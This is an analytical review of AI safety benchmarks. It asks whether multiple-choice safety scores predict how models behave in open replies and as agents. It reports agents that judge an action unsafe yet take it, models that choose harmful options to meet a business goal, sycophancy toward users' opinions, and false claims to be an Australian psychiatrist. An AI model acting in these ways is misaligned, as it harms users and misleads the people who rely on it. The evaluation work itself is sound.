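The final check of the answer key slightly favoured GPT-4. The researchers rechecked only the questions where GPT-4's answer differed from the key, because the key was correct on 97 of 100 sampled questions where the two matched. If GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer as the key, that answer therefore stayed in the key and counted as right. Such errors affected about 3% of questions, so they could explain only part of GPT-4's lead.

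Zhang and colleagues also asked whether models that choose the safe option write safe replies. They took 70 difficult Chinese questions, ten from each area, and turned each into two ordinary requests. One original question was which of several methods safely keep food from drying out in a microwave. In the first request, the user lists the same methods and asks which are good. In the second, the user just asks what to do. The researchers judged six models' replies by hand.

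| Model | Correct option | Safe reply when the user lists methods | Safe reply to the open request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 75.7% | 91.4% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 60.0% | 64.3% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 7B | 54.3% | 60.0% | 81.4% |
| InternLM 7B | 50.0% | 54.3% | 78.6% |
| Llama 2 Chinese 13B | 44.3% | 48.6% | 78.6% |
| Baichuan 13B | 22.9% | 38.6% | 75.7% |

Accuracy on the questions correlated at 0.99 with safe replies to the listed methods and at 0.91 with safe replies to the open requests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models better at recognising safe options are also better at writing safely.

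The correlation of 0.99 is to be expected, because judging a list of methods is nearly the same task as answering the original question. The correlation of 0.91 is better evidence, but with only six models its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. Even a perfect correlation would only show that the scores rank the models correctly. Baichuan 13B got 77% of the questions wrong, yet 76% of its replies to the open requests were safe. The gap may be smaller on ordinary questions, because the researchers had picked questions that at least one of the six models got wrong.

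A model that answers an open request can stick to methods it knows are safe, so it needs to recognise a dangerous method only when the user proposes one. Zhang and colleagues therefore see the low scores as a warning of hidden risks that open requests would not reveal. This is fair as long as readers don't take 22.9% to be the share of safe replies.

### A safety test made from statutes

Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) based *SafeLawBench* on the law because, they argued, earlier safety tests relied on their developers' own opinions of what is unsafe. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write multiple-choice questions from public legal materials in mainland China and Hong Kong. The final set has 24,860 questions, on subjects from national security and domestic violence to housing, employment and pets. A separate set of 1,106 open questions requires written legal advice.

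Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of 20 models, at 80.5%, and the average was 68.8%. Cao and colleagues conclude that the safety of language models is "quite limited".

Some of the questions concern safety in an ordinary sense. Others seem closer to a test of regulatory knowledge. One asks what a Chinese printing firm must do to print packaging for a foreign company (it must report to the provincial publishing department and export everything it prints). Another asks whether a doctor in Hong Kong may play films on DVD in the waiting room. A model that gets these wrong lacks local knowledge, but it would be odd to call it dangerous.

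The researchers intended every wrong option to describe something illegal, so that choosing one would indicate an unsafe model. But not all the wrong options in the published examples are illegal. One question asks what a man should do when a seller bills him for goods he never ordered. The test counts paying the bill as wrong, which is poor advice but not against the law.

### What lowers a SafeLawBench score?

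Lack of local knowledge probably explains much of this. Every model did better on questions about mainland China than on those about Hong Kong, and Cao and colleagues suggest that the models had seen more mainland material in training. When the researchers had models write out their reasoning, weak ones such as Vicuna 7B often failed to recall the relevant law. Others, such as Qwen2.5 14B, sometimes recalled it but applied it wrongly. Both kinds of failure would matter to someone in Hong Kong who asked for legal advice, but they are little evidence of how the same model would respond to a user in London.

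Refusals also count as wrong answers, because the researchers divided the number of correct answers by the total number of questions. They describe the refusals of Claude and DeepSeek-V3 as a sign of effective safety measures, even though those refusals lower the models' safety scores. The effect is small. Vicuna 7B refused most often, on 721 questions, or 2.9% of the test, so no model could have gained more than 2.9 percentage points by answering.

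Trouble with the answer format probably lowered some models' scores more. Five worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen2.5 3B from 62.4% to 69.3%, and examples raised Vicuna 13B from 30.0% to as much as 42.2%. A few examples can't teach a model Chinese law, so much of the gain must come from learning the answer format.

Finally, some questions are faulty. Human reviewers checked 600 questions, 200 from each model that wrote them, and approved 89.8%. Of the 61 they rejected, 52 were unclear and nine had more than one correct option. Gemini wrote 39 of the 61. A common fault was citing a law by number without describing its content.

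The reviewers' checklist covered the format, the clarity of the question, whether only one option was correct, and whether the wrong options were plausible. It had no separate item for checking the answer key against the statute, so the 89.8% does not measure the key's accuracy. The share of questions with a wrong answer in the key could be higher or lower than 10%.

A rough calculation shows how much the faults could matter. Suppose a perfect lawyer answers every sound question correctly and guesses among four options on the faulty 10.2%:

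0.898 + 0.102 × 0.25 ≈ 0.92

The lawyer would score about 92%, so faulty questions could account for up to 8 of the 19.5 points that Claude lost. The true figure is probably lower, since people can often answer an unclear question correctly.

### DeepSeek-R1 moves from fourth to first

The researchers had GPT-4o compare the models' answers to the open questions in pairs, with a reference answer as a guide, and used the results to rank the models. These are the five highest-scoring models on the multiple-choice questions.

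| Model | Multiple choice | Rank | Rank on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.5% | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.7% | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.5% | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.6% | 5 | 2 |

The multiple-choice and open-question rankings agree closely across all 20 models, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but the correlation among these five is −0.5. Medical exams showed the same pattern. Five models are too few to show that the rankings conflict, and the models ranked second to fifth on the open questions scored very close together. GPT-4o's judgements also matched those of human judges only 82% of the time, and less often when two models were similar. Still, someone choosing the safest of these five would have no reason to prefer the one with the highest multiple-choice score.

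In one case, the open answers from Qwen2.5 14B and GLM-4 9B suggested solutions but left out the critical advice to contact the police. DeepSeek-R1 gave detailed steps with correct links.

### The same safety question in two formats

SafeLawBench used different questions for its two formats, so the change in ranking could come from the questions. A better comparison keeps the question and changes only the format. *Fake Alignment* (2023), an early attempt at this, reported a substantial gap between multiple-choice and open versions of the same safety questions. It attributed the gap to mismatched generalisation, meaning that what a model learns in safety training carries over to one kind of question but not another.

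In a newer comparison, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 220 questions from five tests, each in both formats. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. The sycophancy questions test whether a model sides with a user who has just given an opinion. MMLU and a set of factual questions about AI served as comparisons unrelated to safety.

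| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Models did better on MMLU when given answer options, as one would expect, but did better on all three safety tests without them. The difference on BBQ was only 4.9 percentage points, but the error rate was about seven times as high with multiple choice (5.7% against 0.8%).

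One possible reason is that the options show the model the bad answer. A model replying freely to a user's opinion has to produce its own view, while the multiple-choice version lists the flattering answer as an option. Gringras did not test this explanation.

The size of the difference also varied by model. GPT-5.2 gave the independent answer to 57.1% of the sycophancy questions with options and 60.0% without, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 42.1% to 75.0%. Claude trailed GPT-5.2 by 15 points when the options were shown and led by 15 when they were removed. With only 70 questions, either lead could be partly due to chance, but a 30-point swing is hard to explain that way.

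A program marked the letter answers, but another language model judged the open replies, so a lenient judge could have produced part of the difference between formats. A check of 30 BBQ replies found no sign of leniency. The same judge also gave no overall advantage to open replies about AI facts, though ten questions are too few to rule leniency out. Gringras treats the differences as properties of the whole test procedure rather than as changes in how safe the models are.

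A larger experiment in the same paper shows that scores can fall when software changes the format unnoticed. Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, a program that calls the model several times to complete one job. In one common design, the first call splits the task into parts, other calls work on the parts, and the last call combines the results. When Gringras gave six models safety questions through this kind of scaffold, their combined score on four tests fell by 7.3 points. Their score on TruthfulQA fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

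The calls that worked on the parts rarely received the answer options. When Gringras added the options to those calls, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost on a set of 200 questions, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing. A good part of the loss probably came from the missing options, so the lower scores alone don't show that the scaffold made the models more biased and less truthful.

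### Judging an action and choosing it

Open questions still only test what a model writes. Many models now work as agents that send files, change permissions and run commands. A safety question for an agent can be about whether an action is safe or about what to do next. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to these two kinds of question.

For one study, researchers wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take a particular action, such as uploading a file. The situations in each pair differ by one fact, such as whether the company's policy permits or forbids the upload. Six models did three separate tasks for each situation: judge whether to allow or block the action, choose between taking it and stopping, and continue the job with any action they liked.

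The researchers measured how much the single fact changed the response:

effect on judgement = P(block | unsafe) − P(block | safe)

effect on action = P(take the action | safe) − P(take the action | unsafe)

A perfect model would score 100 points on both, and a model that ignored the fact would score zero.

| Model | Judging the action | Taking it or stopping | Choosing freely |
|---|---|---|---|
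| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

The fact affected every model's actions less than its judgements. GLM is the extreme case. It blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions when asked for a judgement, but chose 98.3% of them when free to continue. Since these figures add up to 157.7%, GLM must have both blocked and chosen the same action in at least 57.7% of the unsafe situations. For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives at least 42.5%.

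The judgement scores also did not indicate which models would act in line with their judgements. GLM ranked third on judgement and last on free choice, while Mistral ranked fifth on judgement and third on free choice.

Part of the difference came from how the researchers presented the choice. In a follow-up experiment, they varied the presentation and the available actions separately. The safety fact influenced the models' choices more when the researchers asked for a single decision with nothing to follow than when they asked the models to carry on with the job. This gap appeared in all six models and ranged from 8 to 29 points. Limiting the options to taking the proposed action or stopping helped some models and hurt others. A tester therefore can't convert a judgement score into an action score with a fixed correction.

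The experiment recorded only the first action a model chose, before any tool ran, so a model that would have noticed the problem a step later got no credit. None of the six models is among the strongest current ones. Two human reviewers checked 120 pairs, and both approved 105 of them on every point. Their most common doubt was whether the unsafe version broke a rule. Doubtful pairs would lower all the scores in the table, but they can't easily explain why the same pairs had such different effects on judgement and action.

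Models may also recognise a danger but ignore it to achieve a goal. Chen and colleagues cite *ManagerBench* (2026), which found that models could identify a harmful option and still choose it when it served their assigned business objective.

### Knowing the ethics of a profession

Tests of professional ethics show a similar gap between what models know and how they reply in conversation. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) is based on 392 principles in Australian codes for psychologists and psychiatrists. It has 1,377 multiple-choice questions that test whether a model knows the principles, and 2,612 open questions in which patients, professionals, or others such as parents make requests that could lead the model to break them.

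GPT-5 mini checked each open reply for eight kinds of violation, including breaches of confidentiality, false claims and misleading professional credentials. A reply counted as ethical if it met a basic standard of quality and contained no violations. The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Ethics questions correct | Ethical replies |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron3 14B | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Baichuan-M1 14B | 77.8% | 78.3% |
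| Qwen2.5 14B | 75.3% | 84.8% |
| Med42 8B | 61.9% | 37.5% |
| MentaLLaMA 13B | 21.4% | 60.8% |
| SQPsychLLM 8B | 10.2% | 9.7% |

Meditron3 14B scored highest on knowledge of the principles but broke them in more of its replies than Qwen2.5 14B, the general model it was built from. Across all 14 models, the correlation between the two columns is 0.76. It falls to 0.61 without SQPsychLLM, which was trained on therapy conversations and often failed to produce a usable reply. Knowledge and behaviour are therefore related here, but too loosely to use one as a measure of the other.

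Some violations can't occur in a multiple-choice test, because the model answers only with a letter. For example, a reply that begins "As a psychiatrist in Australia" misleads the patient about who is answering. Shen and colleagues counted about 1,000 such false or misleading credentials for models such as Llama 2 13B, which gave them in more than 38% of its replies. Many models also referred Australians to American services, including a suicide hotline that is no use to them.

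The refusal rate was no better a guide to how ethical a model's replies were. Med42 declined about a third of the requests but still had one of the lowest shares of ethical replies. A refusal may be cold or leave a distressed person with no other source of help.

The study has two main weaknesses. Only a language model marked the open replies, and no tested model had more than 14 billion parameters. The larger models that most people use might show a smaller gap.

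### Do safety scores measure general ability?

Gringras cites *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, for the finding that scores on many safety tests rise and fall with a model's general ability. If so, a company that made a more capable model could present its higher safety score as progress on safety, even if the company had done no safety work.

The four Qwen2.5 models tested on SafeLawBench scored 62.4%, 70.9%, 74.9% and 77.6%, from smallest to largest. The larger models could score higher without being more careful, because they remember more law and follow instructions better.

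A safety test can still be useful if its scores are linked to ability, since safe advice depends partly on knowledge. The link becomes a problem when the test is meant to measure something else, such as willingness to disagree with the user or to stop an unfinished job. Kearns's method of adjusting for model size, described earlier for medical exams, could help separate knowledge from these other traits.

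Not every safety score rises with ability. On the full set of sycophancy questions, the leading models Gringras tested chose the independent answer only 33.8% of the time, though they were far more capable than the models of 2023. If strong models still do badly on a test, the test is more likely to measure something separate from ability, although it could just be badly designed.

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit from July 2026, extended the question to agents by comparing several agent-safety tests with safety outcomes outside those tests. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the official scores, the rankings and the outside outcomes could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

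It is also unclear whether "safety" is one quality that a single score could capture. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined score from four tests at 0.25, where 1 would be perfect. The interval around that estimate runs from 0 to 0.88, so the combined score could be nearly useless or very good.

### Safety tests that a ruler could pass

A model may be able to tell a safe situation from an unsafe one without noticing the danger, just as it can sometimes find the right option without reading the question. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, looked for clues that would make this possible in six tests that combine a picture with a request. In one pair of test items, a user asks for the best camera settings to photograph moving trains. The answer key marks the item with a picture of a rail yard from above as safe and the one with the view from the track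 as unsafe.

In the chat part of MSSBench, the test that pair comes from, the size of the picture was enough to predict the right answer in most cases. A rule that called every picture with a side longer than 640 pixels unsafe was right in 82.3% of 1,200 cases. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 88.4%, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.2%. The sizes differed because the safe pictures came from a standard photo collection and the unsafe ones from a web search.

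There is no sign that the commercial models used this clue, since none did measurably worse on the cases where the rule fails. On a corrected set of 88 pairs with matching sizes, the rule fell to 50%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.0%. But after the audit, a score of 82% on this test no longer looks like evidence that a system can recognise danger.

The other five tests had no comparable flaw in their picture files, but some had other clues to the answer. In HoliSafe, a safe and an unsafe request share one picture. Without the picture, the best model still gave an unsafe request a higher risk score than a safe one 91% of the time, so a high score on HoliSafe is weak evidence that a model uses the picture. The audit looked for clues like these, not errors in the answer key, so it doesn't show how many of the situations experts would mark differently.

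Barrios and Barrios also compared whether two small models recognised risks with whether they warned the user about them. When given a safety instruction and asked to classify the scenes, both models rated the unsafe scene as riskier in at least 92% of 150 pairs. The researchers then gave the models only the request, as a user would. Three other language models judged whether each reply warned of any risk, and their majority verdict closely matched the judgement of two people on a sample of replies.

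| Model | Unsafe scene rated riskier | Warned in unsafe scenes | Warned in safe scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.0% | 55.3% | 45.3% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 92.7% | 24.7% | 26.0% |

LFM2.5 warned the user about as often when there was no danger as when there was. When a user standing on a railway track asked about photographing trains, both models explained shutter speeds and neither mentioned the track. Only one condition included an instruction to think about safety, which may account for some of the difference. But real users don't include that instruction, while a multiple-choice safety question always implies it.

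### When is recognising the rule enough?

A company might use one model to approve or block the actions of another, or to sort users' posts into permitted and forbidden. Such a model receives a case and a fixed set of verdicts, so a multiple-choice test with realistic cases is close to its actual work. The judgement column in SameFact applies directly to this kind of model, and the best score in that column was well below 100.

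A low score can also be useful to the developer of a chatbot or an agent. If the model often marks a dangerous method as safe, the developer has learned about a gap that a user could run into by proposing that method. The developer should first rule out refusals, trouble with the answer format and faulty questions as causes of the low score.

Testers need to watch how a model behaves to measure anything it has to do unprompted, such as raising a danger the user hasn't mentioned, asking for a missing fact, admitting that it isn't a psychiatrist, or abandoning a task halfway through. They can use the same scenarios as the exam, as SameFact does, with the safety fact placed among the ordinary details of the job. They also need safe versions of each scenario, because a model that warned about everything would otherwise get full marks.

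Showing that a model rarely fails by observing its behaviour takes many more trials than people tend to expect. If a model behaves safely in all of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an agent that handles a thousand such situations a day would fail about ten times a day.
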